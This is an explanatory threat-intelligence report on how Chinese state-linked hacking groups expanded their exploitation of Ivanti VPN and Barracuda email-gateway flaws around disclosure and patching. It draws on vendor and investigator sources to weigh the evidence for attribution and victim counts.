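# State exploitation surges between vulnerability disclosure and patching, and what they mean for AI labs

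## What happens between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw. Government-backed hacking groups collect exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about, because no repair, or patch, exists for them yet. Some of these groups use such an exploit sparingly for months, then use it against almost everyone they can reach around the time the flaw is disclosed or patched. This causes a sharp rise in victims, called a surge. In The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*, Sveva Vittoria Scenarelli of the security firm Recorded Future, which owns the outlet, traces the pattern back at least to 2021, when several Chinese groups abruptly began attacking Microsoft Exchange mail servers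 around the time the patches were released. An AI lab that runs the affected software faces a surge like any other organisation, even if the group had no earlier interest in the lab.

The number of known victims can rise quickly after a flaw is disclosed. The US company Ivanti sells Connect Secure, a VPN that staff use to log in to an office network from outside. On 10 January 2024 it disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on the device without logging in. It said fewer than ten customers were affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivanti Zero-Days Exploited By Multiple Actors Globally*. Within a week Volexity, the security firm that had discovered the attacks, scanned about 50,000 addresses and found more than 1,700 hacked devices, some of them in governments and armed forces, according to SecurityWeek's *Government, Military Targeted as Widespread Exploitation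 of Ivanti Zero-Days Begins*.

### From discovery to a finished fix

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides the process into six phases in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. This sequence fits flaws that well-meaning researchers find. When an attacker finds a flaw first, the attacks happen alongside these phases and often trigger them.

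At first, only the finder knows about the flaw. An attacker who finds one can break into any machine within reach that runs the software, and the machine's owner has no patch to install and no published warning signs to look for. The risk of detection holds the attacker back. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told The Record that every use of such an exploit puts it at risk, which is a reason to keep the list of targets short. Using an exploit anyway, and accepting that it will be discovered and lost, is called burning it.

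Attackers can exploit a flaw for months or years before anyone discloses it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months and averaged 312 days. These figures are old and cover only flaws that someone eventually caught.

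Some vendors now find their own flaws much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds and exploits flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the number of flaws these firms disclosed then more than doubled relative to Chinese firms without access. Flaws in their products also became about 70% less likely to be already under attack when disclosed. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so most of the extra discoveries were probably flaws that no attacker had yet found.

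The vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the software, usually learns of a flaw from a researcher, who reports it directly, through a bounty programme that pays for valid reports, or through a coordinator. The researcher commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing details. Governments may also learn of the flaw at this point. Mosk notes that since September 2021 Chinese rules have required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. The Ivanti flaws came to light through an attack. Volexity noticed an intruder moving around a customer's network in early December 2023, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency. A vendor that learns of a flaw this way has to write the fix while attacks are already under way.

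While the vendor checks the report and prepares a patch, its engineers know about the flaw but its customers do not. An attacker who already has an exploit can still use it. In open-source software, the fix appears in public source code before it reaches users in an update, and the time between the two is called the patch gap. During this gap, attackers who did not know about the flaw can learn of it by reading the fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a flaw whose recorded patch was a source code change not yet included in any release, so users could not install it.

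Some vendors also warn selected partners shortly before releasing a patch. The Microsoft Active Protections Program, for example, gives security companies early details so that they can prepare their defences. This helps customers, but it also means that more people know a patch is coming, which is one way attackers may learn that the flaw will soon be fixed.

### Disclosure, patch and installation

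Disclosure is the public announcement of a flaw, and it may come before, with or after the patch. Vendors usually announce a flaw and release its patch together, often on fixed dates, as Microsoft does every month. When attacks are already under way, they may have to announce the flaw before a patch is ready. On 10 January Ivanti could offer only a mitigation, a temporary measure that blocks an attack without repairing the flaw. It expected to release patches from the week of 22 January. CISA reported that attackers soon developed a way around the mitigation.

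Once a flaw is publicly disclosed, defenders can search for intruders, and attackers who never had the exploit can start building one. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks rose after disclosure by a factor of up to 100,000, but this increase does not show who the attackers were.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before users can install a fix for it. By this definition, the Ivanti flaws remained zero-days for at least twelve days after they were publicly disclosed. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, who track zero-days for Google, use the same definition in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026) and counted 90 in 2025. Mosk instead counts flaws that were already under attack when they became public, so totals from different sources may differ.

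Once the patch is out, the flaw is called an n-day, and attackers can still exploit it on machines that have not installed the fix. Google's analysts put the mean time from patch to first exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and at an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figure means that exploitation begins, on average, before the patch. A few zero-days exploited unnoticed for months can pull the whole average below zero, so the typical flaw may still be patched before attackers exploit it.

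The last step is for users to install the patch, which CISA advises doing within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure. Until they do, anyone with the exploit can still get in, and patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Intruders on servers and VPNs commonly plant a web shell, a small program that lets them send commands later. On Ivanti devices they also took the stored logins. Both web shells and stolen logins can let intruders back into the network after it is patched. CISA's laboratory tests indicated that an intruder might keep full control of an Ivanti device even after a factory reset. Access gained before patching may therefore remain valuable long after the spread of patches has made the exploit less useful.

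Patches can also fail. On 8 July 2025, Microsoft released fixes for two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server. Less than two weeks later it had to issue another set, because attackers had found a way around the first.

### Why edge devices recur

These episodes often involve edge devices, such as VPNs or email gateways, which sit on the border of a network and can be reached from the internet. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation they could attribute to state espionage groups in 2025 targeted edge devices and security appliances.

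An edge device has to accept connections from the internet so that authorised users can log in. An attacker can therefore reach it from anywhere, without tricking an employee into opening anything. Attackers can also build a target list by scanning the internet for devices of the same model, much as Volexity scanned to count its 1,700 victims. The device also handles logins, and in some of the Ivanti cases that CISA investigated, the intruders moved from the VPN to the system that manages the organisation's accounts and took it over.

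Intrusions are also hard to detect on edge devices such as routers and VPNs. Most of these devices lack the security software that office computers often run to record suspicious behaviour and raise an alarm. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, adds that they have little storage and that intruders' programs may exist only in memory, so investigators find few traces (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders using one such program stayed for nearly 400 days, whereas organisations typically keep their logs for 90. Ivanti's customers had a tool for checking whether anyone had altered their devices, but CISA found web shells on devices that had passed the check. These problems make the quiet months before a surge hardest to reconstruct on edge devices, where those months matter most. They are also why Charrier and colleagues, who counted 14 zero-days in edge devices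 in 2025, think the true figure is higher.

Many organisations also expose Exchange and SharePoint servers to the internet. These are not strictly edge devices, but attackers can scan for them in the same way.

### Telling one surge from another

The terms "surge" and "mass exploitation" each cover three different events. The group that first used the flaw may widen its attacks before disclosure. It may widen them after disclosure, in the days before most users have patched. Or other attackers may start using the flaw. These new attackers raise the total even if the original group carries on as before, so their arrival is not evidence that a careful state group has changed its behaviour.

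These events often overlap. Scenarelli described how the Chinese group that first exploited a flaw hears that a patch is coming and attacks on a mass scale, and then many other Chinese groups suddenly start using the same flaw.

Dates help to separate them, up to a point. Anyone who exploits a flaw before disclosure has private knowledge of it, but may not be the original group. Microsoft found signs that three China-based groups had been trying to exploit the SharePoint flaws since 7 July 2025, the day before the first patches. Good dates are also scarce. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and for only 875, it was the first detection by a sensor. None had a published date for the report to the vendor, the date an investigator would most like to compare with the start of a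 surge.

Investigators identify the group from what the intruders leave behind. Volexity judged with medium confidence that the original group was responsible for the widespread Ivanti attacks, because the intruders had planted an identical web shell and moved so quickly after publication. Vumetric's *Ivanti zero-day exploits explode as bevy of attackers get in* (2024) reports that Christopher Glyer of Microsoft also attributed mass exploitation to the "same actor" and dated it to 11 January. The web shell is stronger evidence than the speed, because a second group that had received the exploit in advance could have moved just as quickly. Charrier and colleagues believe that Chinese groups have become better at sharing exploits with one another.

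Other investigators saw more than one attacker. Mandiant's *Cutting Edge, Part 3* describes mass attempts after 10 January by "a small number" of groups linked to China. TechTarget reported that logs recorded attempts by others, including a group that Volexity tracks separately. These accounts are compatible with Volexity's if one group made most of the successful break-ins and the others mostly failed. Some of the attempts were probably scans by security researchers.

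Newcomers may also be identifiable by their choice of victims. In the SharePoint attacks, the security firm Check Point saw attackers target governments in North America and Europe early on, but the later malware it analysed was mostly in Spanish and related to Latin America.

Part of any apparent surge may come from investigators looking harder for break-ins. Ivanti's figure of fewer than ten covered the customers it knew about, while Volexity's covered devices it found by scanning the internet. The scan could not detect break-ins on devices that were offline or already had the mitigation, so the true number was probably higher. Some of the 1,700 break-ins could have happened before disclosure, though Glyer's starting date of 11 January suggests that most did not.

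### How security firms name the groups

Each firm names groups from its own evidence. Mandiant uses UNC and a number for an "uncategorized" cluster of activity, and Volexity uses UTA and a number, so Mandiant calls the Ivanti attackers UNC5221 and Volexity calls them UTA0178. Microsoft uses weather names. Typhoon marks a group that it attributes to China, and Storm with a number is a temporary name for a group whose origin or identity it has not yet established with high confidence. In July 2026, Google began replacing its older labels with two-word names in which "Castle" stands for China (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). The group long known as APT31 is Violet Typhoon to Microsoft and Tide Castle to Google. Such matches are approximate because no two firms see the same set of intrusions.

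Attributing a set of intrusions to a state requires two separate judgements, that one group carried them out and that the group works for a government. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* grades the link between the intrusions and a group. "Confirmed" means full confidence, "suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and "possible" means low confidence, depending on how many features the intrusions share with the group's known activity and how distinctive those features are. Even when the link to a group is confirmed, the group's link to a state can be much weaker. Volexity called UTA0178 only "likely" linked to China.

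The link to a state is often harder to establish, because Chinese state units, contractors and criminals can look much alike from outside. Microsoft lists Storm-2603 among the three China-based groups that attacked SharePoint, but the group deploys ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Pilling told The Record that the group looked like a criminal operation and that he had seen nothing to convince him it was more than that, though he would not rule out that it was also selling what it stole to Chinese intelligence.

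## What did the hackers behind the Ivanti attacks do once they were exposed?

For more than five weeks before the disclosure of 10 January 2024, the hacking group UTA0178, also called UNC5221, exploited two flaws in Ivanti devices against very few organisations. By the day after disclosure, the group was probably breaking into Ivanti devices wherever it could find them. In 2025 investigators linked the group to two more campaigns against Ivanti devices but did not report another surge.

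### Five weeks of quiet use

Mandiant dates the earliest attack it found to 3 December 2023 (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024, *Cutting Edge, Part 2*). On the network where it caught the intruders that month, Volexity found web shells on several web servers and reconstructed both exploits from a copy of a machine's memory (Paganini, 2024, *Experts warn of mass exploitation of Ivanti Connect Secure VPN flaws*). The intruders had also recorded keystrokes and collected logins (Uren, 2024, *PRC*, an issue of a security newsletter).

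Volexity reported the flaws to Ivanti in early December, according to The Record, so Ivanti knew about them for roughly a month before its customers did. The mitigation may have been ready a few days before its release, since its file name contains the date 7 January. During that month, the group could have learned from a leak, or by noticing Volexity's investigation, that it was about to lose its exploits. If it did, there is no known sign that it acted on the warning.

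There were still very few known victims at disclosure. Ivanti's "fewer than ten" may have meant just one, since Uren writes that Volexity and Ivanti had found only one hacked organisation. On 11 January Mandiant put the number of hacked devices at fewer than 20, according to Vumetric.

Ivanti planned to release patches in stages by software version, with the last due in the week of 19 February, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anyone who read the announcement, including the attackers, could tell that the exploits would keep working on any device without the mitigation until its patch came out.

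### The jump on 11 January

Soon after publishing its findings, Volexity detected widespread scanning by someone who seemed to know the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *1,700 Ivanti VPN devices compromised. Are yours among them?* (2024). Several organisations also told the firm about break-ins on 11 January. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, dates the escalation to the same day, as does Ivanti in a statement reported in TechRadar's *Ivanti VPN zero-day flaws are now being attacked en masse*.

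The dated evidence indicates that the attacks widened after disclosure. Volexity's scan could not date the break-ins, but the compromised devices it found carried a slightly altered version of the December web shell. The break-ins with this version that victims reported to Volexity dated from 11 January. The group may have added some victims in the last days before disclosure, but a large expansion is less likely because Volexity, Mandiant and Ivanti were already looking for victims and had found few.

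This order of events differs from the pattern Scenarelli described, in which a group hears that a patch is coming and attacks before the public knows. The Ivanti attackers did not need inside information. The Stack's *Ivanti VPN appliance exploitation now happening at scale* presents the public announcement as the trigger, and the dates fit that reading.

### How Volexity counted the victims

The figure of 1,700 includes only devices carrying one web shell, which Volexity named GIFTEDVISITOR. After examining some of the newly hacked devices, the firm developed a way to check for it over the internet. It ran the check against a list of Connect Secure addresses, and by Sunday 14 January it had found the web shell on more than 1,700 devices.

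Help Net Security puts the list at roughly 30,000 addresses and SecurityWeek at about 50,000. The lower figure is closer to other counts of devices exposed to the internet that month. *The Mass Exploitation of Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), from the internet-mapping company Censys, found just over 26,000 on 22 January, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks found 28,474 at the end of the month, according to NetSec.news (2024). The higher figure could still be right, because a list can include addresses where no device is running any more. The number of victims is the same either way, but the share of scanned addresses with the web shell is nearly 6% on the shorter list and a little over 3% on the longer one.

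Volexity thought its count was too low, partly because the scan missed devices whose owners had applied the mitigation. The mitigation blocked the route into a device but did not remove a web shell already on it, so a device compromised on 11 January and mitigated on 12 January would have dropped out of the count with the web shell still in place. The scan would also have missed intruders who used a different tool. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Volexity as saying that the attacks had affected "thousands of machines".

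Later counts were lower than Volexity's. On 22 January, Censys found 412 devices with code that steals users' logins. Its total for all the backdoors it could detect was 492, according to SC Media's *Onslaught of attacks aimed at Ivanti zero-days continues*. Palo Alto Networks had found 610 hacked devices by 23 January. These figures do not show that Volexity had overcounted, because some owners had cleaned their devices or taken them offline by then, and each firm searched for different traces.

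### Evidence that the original group was responsible

Volexity's main evidence was that the web shells on the newly hacked devices matched the one from its December investigation except for the encryption key, which protects the intruder's commands. The Stack quotes the firm as saying the attackers probably gave each victim a different key. This would have stopped anyone who obtained one key from taking over the other devices. Separate keys also suggest that the attackers had prepared a largely automated process, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that much of the activity after disclosure was automated.

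A copycat could in principle have carried out the attacks, because Volexity had publicly described the web shell on 10 January. But the copycat would have had to rebuild the web shell, obtain a working exploit that nobody had yet published and attack devices around the world within about a day. A more serious alternative is that a second group had received both tools beforehand.

Glyer of Microsoft cited Volexity's new figures when he blamed the same group, so his statement may not be an independent judgement. Mandiant's evidence is stronger because it came from the firm's own investigations of hacked customers. Lin and colleagues found that UNC5221 was active before disclosure and in the broad attacks afterwards. They also said that related groups might be behind some of the activity, and that others had probably adopted some of the same tools.

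On this evidence, UTA0178 probably caused most of the jump between 11 and 14 January. The claim that the group is linked to the Chinese government is harder to check. Uren notes that Volexity said it had reason to believe the group was a Chinese state actor but did not give its reasons, and that Mandiant did not name a country in its first report.

### The newcomers

In the logs of several devices, Volexity found attempted break-ins by attackers with "noticeably poorer operational security", meaning they took less care to hide their tools and tracks. It tracked one of these newcomers as UTA0188. Help Net Security suggests that someone had shared the exploits, or that other attackers had built their own from the published descriptions, as security researchers had already done.

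The range of attackers soon grew much wider. By 19 January the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen criminals using the flaws to install cryptominers, programs that use a victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency. By April Mandiant had counted eight clusters of activity exploiting one or more of the Ivanti flaws, according to Jikguard's *Chinese Threat Actors Deploy New TTPs to Exploit Ivanti Vulnerabilities* (2024). The internet company Akamai recorded about 250,000 attempts a day from more than 3,300 addresses in 18 countries, according to ITPro's *Ivanti Connect Secure flaws have been targeted 250,000 times a day*. Many of these attempts would have failed or come from researchers, so they cannot be compared with Volexity's 1,700 successful break-ins.

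Figures from the second half of January onwards therefore give little information about the original group. Even the login-stealing code that Censys counted is weak evidence of the group's involvement. UNC5221 used this kind of code, but Lin and colleagues found so many variants that they declined to attribute all of them to the group.

### The victims and what happened to them

The victims ranged from small businesses to some of the world's largest companies. Paganini lists government and military departments, national telecoms companies, defence contractors, technology firms, banks, consultancies and aerospace companies. Volexity thought the attackers had chosen devices indiscriminately. Large organisations like those on Paganini's list are the usual buyers of corporate VPNs, so their presence among the victims does not show that the attackers selected them, even though a state espionage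 group would want to get into many of them.

Nobody has published how many of the 1,700 break-ins led to theft from the network behind the device. Lin and colleagues saw intruders exploring internal networks, moving between machines and taking data in only "a limited number of victim environments". Their observation covers the cases Mandiant worked on, and organisations that call in investigators are more likely than others to have suffered a serious intrusion.

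*What are 'Unknown Unknowns'?* (2024), by the security company Darktrace, gives a second partial view, describing attacks on Darktrace's own customers from 15 January. Most of the hacked devices sent hundreds of megabytes of what appeared to be system information to the same outside address. In many cases the intruders also installed a program probably meant to control the device remotely. In several they used valid logins to reach other machines inside the network, and in one they installed a cryptominer. Darktrace gives no totals and does not say which group carried out which intrusion, so its account cannot show how UTA0178 treated its victims.

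Both accounts are consistent with attackers who first collected access in bulk and later followed up on a minority of victims. UNC5221 seems to have prepared for this before its exposure. Mandiant concluded from the custom malware on early victims that the group had planned to stay inside a subset of high-priority targets after Ivanti released a patch, SecurityBrief Asia reported. Patching does not remove this kind of lasting access. For most of the 1,700 organisations, the intrusion may have gone no further than the web shell, but they could not safely assume so because the attackers wiped logs.

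### A third flaw and a second surge

Ivanti released its first patches on 31 January, three weeks after disclosure, and had patched every supported version by 3 April. On 31 January it also disclosed two more flaws. Attackers were already using one of them, CVE-2024-21893 (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue), which let them reach restricted parts of the device without logging in. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2024), an alert from a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, explains that attackers used this flaw to get around the mitigation and then ran commands through one of the two original flaws. Customers who had followed Ivanti's advice were exposed again, and the US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the devices.

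Lin and colleagues described the attacks that used this flaw to get around the mitigation as highly targeted, limited and distinct from the mass exploitation. The intruder planted a web shell, then removed the traces and restored the device to a clean state, so that a later check with Ivanti's tool might find nothing. Mandiant later attributed this work to UNC5325, a suspected Chinese group that it tracks separately from UNC5221. At least one other careful group was therefore still choosing its targets during the mass exploitation.

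Attacks again rose quickly after disclosure. Shadowserver saw attempts on 2 February, hours before the security firm Rapid7 published a technical analysis, and many more afterwards, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Latest Ivanti zero-day comes under mass exploitation*. The attempts came from 170 addresses and far outnumbered those against Ivanti's other recent flaws. But nobody has shown that UNC5325 or UNC5221 caused the rise. The early attempts show that someone had a working exploit before the analysis appeared, and the later ones could have come from almost anyone who read it. The January surge is much better evidence of a state group changing its behaviour, because a distinctive tool connects the attacks before and after disclosure.

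### Did the group do it again in 2025?

A year later, attackers were again using an unknown flaw in Connect Secure. The flaw, CVE-2025-0282, was a memory error that let an outsider run commands on the device without logging in. Ivanti disclosed it on 8 January 2025. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) traced attacks back to mid-December 2024. The early part of the campaign looks much like that of the previous winter, with about three weeks of quiet use before disclosure.

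Mandiant was slower to name the attacker this time. TechTarget reported that Mandiant recognised a family of malware it had previously seen only from a Chinese group called UNC5337, but did not at first attribute the new attacks to that group. Mandiant judged with medium confidence that UNC5337 was part of UNC5221, and later attributed the attacks to UNC5221. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain* (2025) reports that Silk Typhoon, the group Microsoft blames for the 2021 Exchange attacks, also exploited an Ivanti zero-day in January 2025. The two firms may be tracking some of the same hackers under different names, or two groups may have had the exploit.

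Ivanti said that a limited number of devices had been attacked, according to Kroll's *Ivanti Discloses Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2025). Later counts put the victims in the hundreds, but no investigator has tied a jump in victims after 8 January to UNC5221, as Volexity did for the jump in 2024. One possible reason is that Ivanti released patches for Connect Secure on the day of disclosure, so the group could not count on having weeks to use the exploit before a patch arrived.

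Ivanti fixed the other flaw of 2025, CVE-2025-22457, on 11 February but believed that it could only make a device crash, according to Wiz's *Critical Ivanti Connect Secure vulnerability exploited by China-nexus actor*. The flaw actually let an outsider run commands. Larsen's *UNC5221 Exploits Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day to Deploy TRAILBLAZE and BRUSHFIRE* reports that UNC5221 probably discovered this by studying the patch and was attacking unpatched devices by mid-March. Ivanti disclosed the danger on 3 April, so many owners had had a fix available for seven weeks without knowing how urgent it was. ITPro's *Hackers are targeting Ivanti VPN users again* notes that the flaw also affected an older product line that Ivanti had stopped supporting.

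CVE-2025-22457 was already an n-day when the attacks began, although some accounts call it a zero-day. It is a weaker test of whether the group surges once exposed, because every customer who had installed the February update was already safe. There is no known evidence that UNC5221 widened its attacks after 3 April.

A surge in 2025 would also have been harder to detect. In 2024 the attackers left the same web shell on well over a thousand devices, and Volexity found a way to detect it remotely. In the spring of 2025 UNC5221 used a loader that ran only in memory and a backdoor that sent nothing until it received instructions, which left less for a scan to find. Even so, there is good evidence of a surge by this group in only one of the three episodes, when Ivanti announced the flaws without a patch.

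## How did the hackers in Barracuda's email gateways respond to the patch?

In May 2023 the US security company Barracuda Networks patched its email gateways, and the hackers already inside them stepped up their activity twice within about three weeks. Mandiant calls the group UNC4841 and has high confidence that it spied for China, but has not matched it to any previously known group. UNC4841 mostly worked to keep its access to devices it had already compromised, whereas UTA0178 attacked new devices indiscriminately after the Ivanti disclosure of 2024.

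### Seven months before discovery

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an edge device that checks an organisation's incoming email. The flaw, CVE-2023-2868, let an outsider run commands on the device by sending it an email that nobody had to open. Barracuda hired Mandiant to investigate, and *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano et al., 2023) traces the attacks back to 10 October 2022. The attackers made their emails look like crude spam, probably so that analysts would not bother to study them.

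The group appears to have started with a few gateways in mainland China, but it soon attacked much more widely. The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies* describes a first rise in activity in early November 2022 and a lull in late January that coincided with Chinese New Year. Local authorities made up nearly 17% of the US victims Mandiant identified, and some served fewer than 10,000 people. The group broke into most of these local authorities before the end of 2022.

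This campaign was far broader than the one against Ivanti devices before disclosure. Barracuda said the group had hacked 5% of active gateways as of 10 June 2023, according to TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. Rapid7 (2023) counted roughly 11,000 gateways on the internet, which would put the number hacked at about 550, but warned that its count might be too high.

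Almost a third of the victims Mandiant identified were government agencies. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* also lists technology firms, telecoms companies, manufacturers and educational institutions among the main targets, and mentions victims in defence, healthcare and semiconductors. Most of the activity affected the Americas, which may partly reflect where Barracuda's customers are.

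Larsen and colleagues found signs of email theft on only some of the hacked gateways. On a few, the group had searched the stored mail for particular people, including academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong and government officials in Southeast Asia. It also looked for the mail of one government's staff while that government took part in high-level diplomatic meetings.

### The patch and the first surge

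Barracuda noticed malicious activity on 18 May, according to TechTarget's timeline, and identified the flaw the next day. It could update its customers' gateways itself, and it reported in its incident notice (Barracuda, 2023) that every gateway worldwide received a patch on 20 May and a second on 21 May. The company told the public about the flaw on 23 May, so this time the patch came before disclosure.

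The group responded almost at once. On 21 and 22 May it altered two of its backdoors, SEASPY and SALTWATER, to stop Barracuda's clean-up from working. From 22 to 24 May it carried out what Larsen and colleagues call "high frequency operations" against victims in at least 16 countries.

The group had therefore begun to react before the public announcement. An intruder who controls a device can see the vendor's patch arrive, so the group probably learned from the gateways that it had been discovered and would not have needed a leak.

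After the patch, the hackers worked to keep their access to existing victims. They added several ways of keeping their malware running on the gateways, and in some cases they moved on to other machines in the victim's network. From the outside, this looked like a rush to collect more victims. Uren (2023), in *China's Barracuda Hacks Were Just Plain Rude*, had assumed the same but reported, after asking Mandiant, that the operations were "all about digging in".

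### How well the evidence separates keeping access from gaining it

Mandiant calls the events of May and June surges because the group's activity rose, though the number of victims apparently did not. As of August 2023, neither Mandiant nor Barracuda had found any gateway newly hacked through the flaw since the patch of 20 May. Their data was better than the data from Volexity's scan of Ivanti devices, because Barracuda could supply information from its entire fleet.

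Even so, Austin Larsen of Mandiant told TechTarget that investigators had a "lack of full visibility into all compromised appliances". Mandiant's August report also describes some high-priority victims as compromised "shortly following Barracuda's remediation guidance". Read literally, this would mean new break-ins after the patch, but Mandiant found none, according to the same report, so the phrase more likely refers to when the group installed its new malware.

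It is less clear what the group would have preferred. Once Barracuda had patched every gateway, UNC4841 could not have used the exploit to gain new victims even if it had wanted to. Ivanti's attackers had three weeks between disclosure and the first patches. The difference between the two cases may be due more to how fast each vendor could patch than to how each group likes to operate.

The two aims also overlap inside a victim's network, because an intruder who moves from the gateway to another machine gains access to that machine and keeps access to the organisation. TechTarget's timeline dates the first such movement to 16 May, two days before Barracuda noticed anything, so the group did not begin it in response to the patch.

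The group could also keep reading some victims' mail without the gateway. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* reports that the hackers found passwords in emails stored on the gateways and used them to log in to webmail accounts. They sent no messages from these accounts and did nothing conspicuous, according to SC Media's *Barracuda ESG hacks focused on China’s ‘high priority targets’*. Mandiant believes they wanted to keep their access to the mailboxes and gather information.

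### The second surge and the victims worth keeping

The second surge began in early June and was the most intense activity Mandiant saw in the campaign. The group tried to install new malware on a small selection of the gateways it had already hacked.

Mandiant found the most widely used new tool, a backdoor called SKIPJACK, on about 5.8% of the hacked gateways, mainly at government and technology organisations. It found another, DEPTHCHARGE, on 2.64%. If the group had hacked about 550 gateways, that would be roughly 30 devices with SKIPJACK and 15 with DEPTHCHARGE. Cybersecurity Dive says DEPTHCHARGE targeted US and foreign government bodies, technology firms and IT providers. A third tool, FOXTROT, could run on other Linux machines and helped the group steal logins and move through a network. The group used FOXTROT only against government or government-related organisations.

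Nobody outside the group knows how it chose these victims, but the pattern fits espionage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) describes a group that first concentrated on governments, then spread to technology companies and many others. After disclosure, the group again prioritised government agencies and high-tech organisations when deploying certain malware. The Record adds that the group typically used the new tools against national governments and technology firms such as managed service providers. These providers run computer systems for other organisations, so hackers who break into one can reach its customers' networks.

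Uren argued that, when discovered, the hackers acted more like a criminal gang than professional spies, because they tried to keep their access on a massive scale and left private companies with an expensive clean-up. M-Trends calls the same campaign meticulous and targeted. Uren was writing in June, before Mandiant had published how few gateways received the new tools. Those figures support the M-Trends description of the second surge, but the group's earlier break-ins at small-town offices were much less selective.

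### Why Barracuda replaced the hardware

The patch closed the flaw but left the malware in place. When Barracuda tried to remove the malware, the hackers changed it. They had also set some of it to start again whenever the gateway restarted, and on some devices they installed a rootkit, a program that hides other programs. Owners could do little to check their gateways for malware, since vendors of such devices typically do not give customers direct access to the operating system.

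On 31 May Barracuda advised customers to stop using hacked gateways and replace them. On 6 June it repeated this advice more urgently, telling customers to replace the hacked devices regardless of which patches were installed. It supplied the replacements for free.

Rapid7 called the move from patching to replacement "fairly stunning" and said this implied that the malware could survive even a complete wipe. Larsen gave TechTarget a more modest explanation. Barracuda chose not to rely on reinstalling the software from the recovery copy stored on each gateway because the attackers were sophisticated and the company could not see everything on the hacked devices. Replacing the hardware meant Barracuda did not have to prove that each device was clean.

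But new hardware did not always get rid of the intruders. Customers commonly export their settings from the old gateway and load them onto the new one. DEPTHCHARGE could hide in those settings and infect the replacement. M-Trends reports that this happened in a few cases, and Mandiant and Barracuda notified the victims.

Customers therefore needed clean settings as well as a clean device. Stolen logins could also keep working after the gateway was gone, so Larsen and colleagues advised victims to change every password and certificate that had been on it and to search the rest of their networks for intruders.

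### What the FBI and Mandiant found in August

On 23 August, the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) called Barracuda's patches "ineffective". The FBI was still seeing active intrusions and considered all affected gateways compromised and vulnerable to the exploit. It told customers to remove the devices immediately. Because the intruders had often hidden their traces, it also told customers to check their network logs for suspicious connections as well as scan the gateway.

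Mandiant published its own findings six days later. It said that a limited number of earlier victims remained at risk, but that it had seen no new break-ins through the flaw since the patch.

The FBI's alert and Mandiant's account agree that intruders were still inside some patched gateways, but they conflict on whether the exploit still worked. The FBI's alert gives no example of a break-in on a gateway that was clean when Barracuda patched it, and the intrusions it mentions could all have relied on malware installed earlier. Mandiant's account is more convincing because it distinguishes new break-ins from old ones and draws on Barracuda's data. The disagreement made little difference to customers with hacked gateways, since those devices were unsafe either way.

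### Had the group prepared for discovery?

Mandiant's August report argued that UNC4841 had expected a clean-up and prepared for it by "creating tooling in advance", as quoted by SC Media. It also said that the campaign was not opportunistic and that the group had the planning and funding to prepare for setbacks. M-Trends, published the following year, is slightly more cautious, concluding that the group "may have anticipated" the replacement of the gateways.

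The best evidence that the group planned ahead is DEPTHCHARGE, a tool that could survive the replacement of a gateway. Mandiant first saw it on 30 May, the day before Barracuda advised customers to replace their gateways, and the group installed it more quickly once the advice was out. The tool also required detailed knowledge of how separate parts of the gateway's software worked together. The group might have learned of Barracuda's plan by reading the company's messages to customers whose gateways it controlled, but there is no known evidence that it did.

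However, 30 May was 11 days after Barracuda identified the flaw. A skilled team that had spent seven months inside the product might have been able to build DEPTHCHARGE in that time, or finish a version already begun. If the tool had been ready from the beginning, the group had good reason to use it on 22 to 24 May, when Barracuda was trying to remove the hackers from the gateways. The group may have held it back to avoid exposing it, but the delay is at least as consistent with the tool being unfinished. A copy dating from before 19 May would be much stronger evidence of preparation, and none is publicly known.

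The first surge looks more like improvisation. The group spent those days modifying malware that was already on the gateways. Early copies of SEASPY contained labels that made the program easier to analyse, and the group removed them only after the patch. A group that expected to have to defend its access could have made these changes earlier. This does not rule out a plan, though. Mandiant points out that attackers have less need to disguise malware for edge devices when discovery usually ends the campaign anyway.

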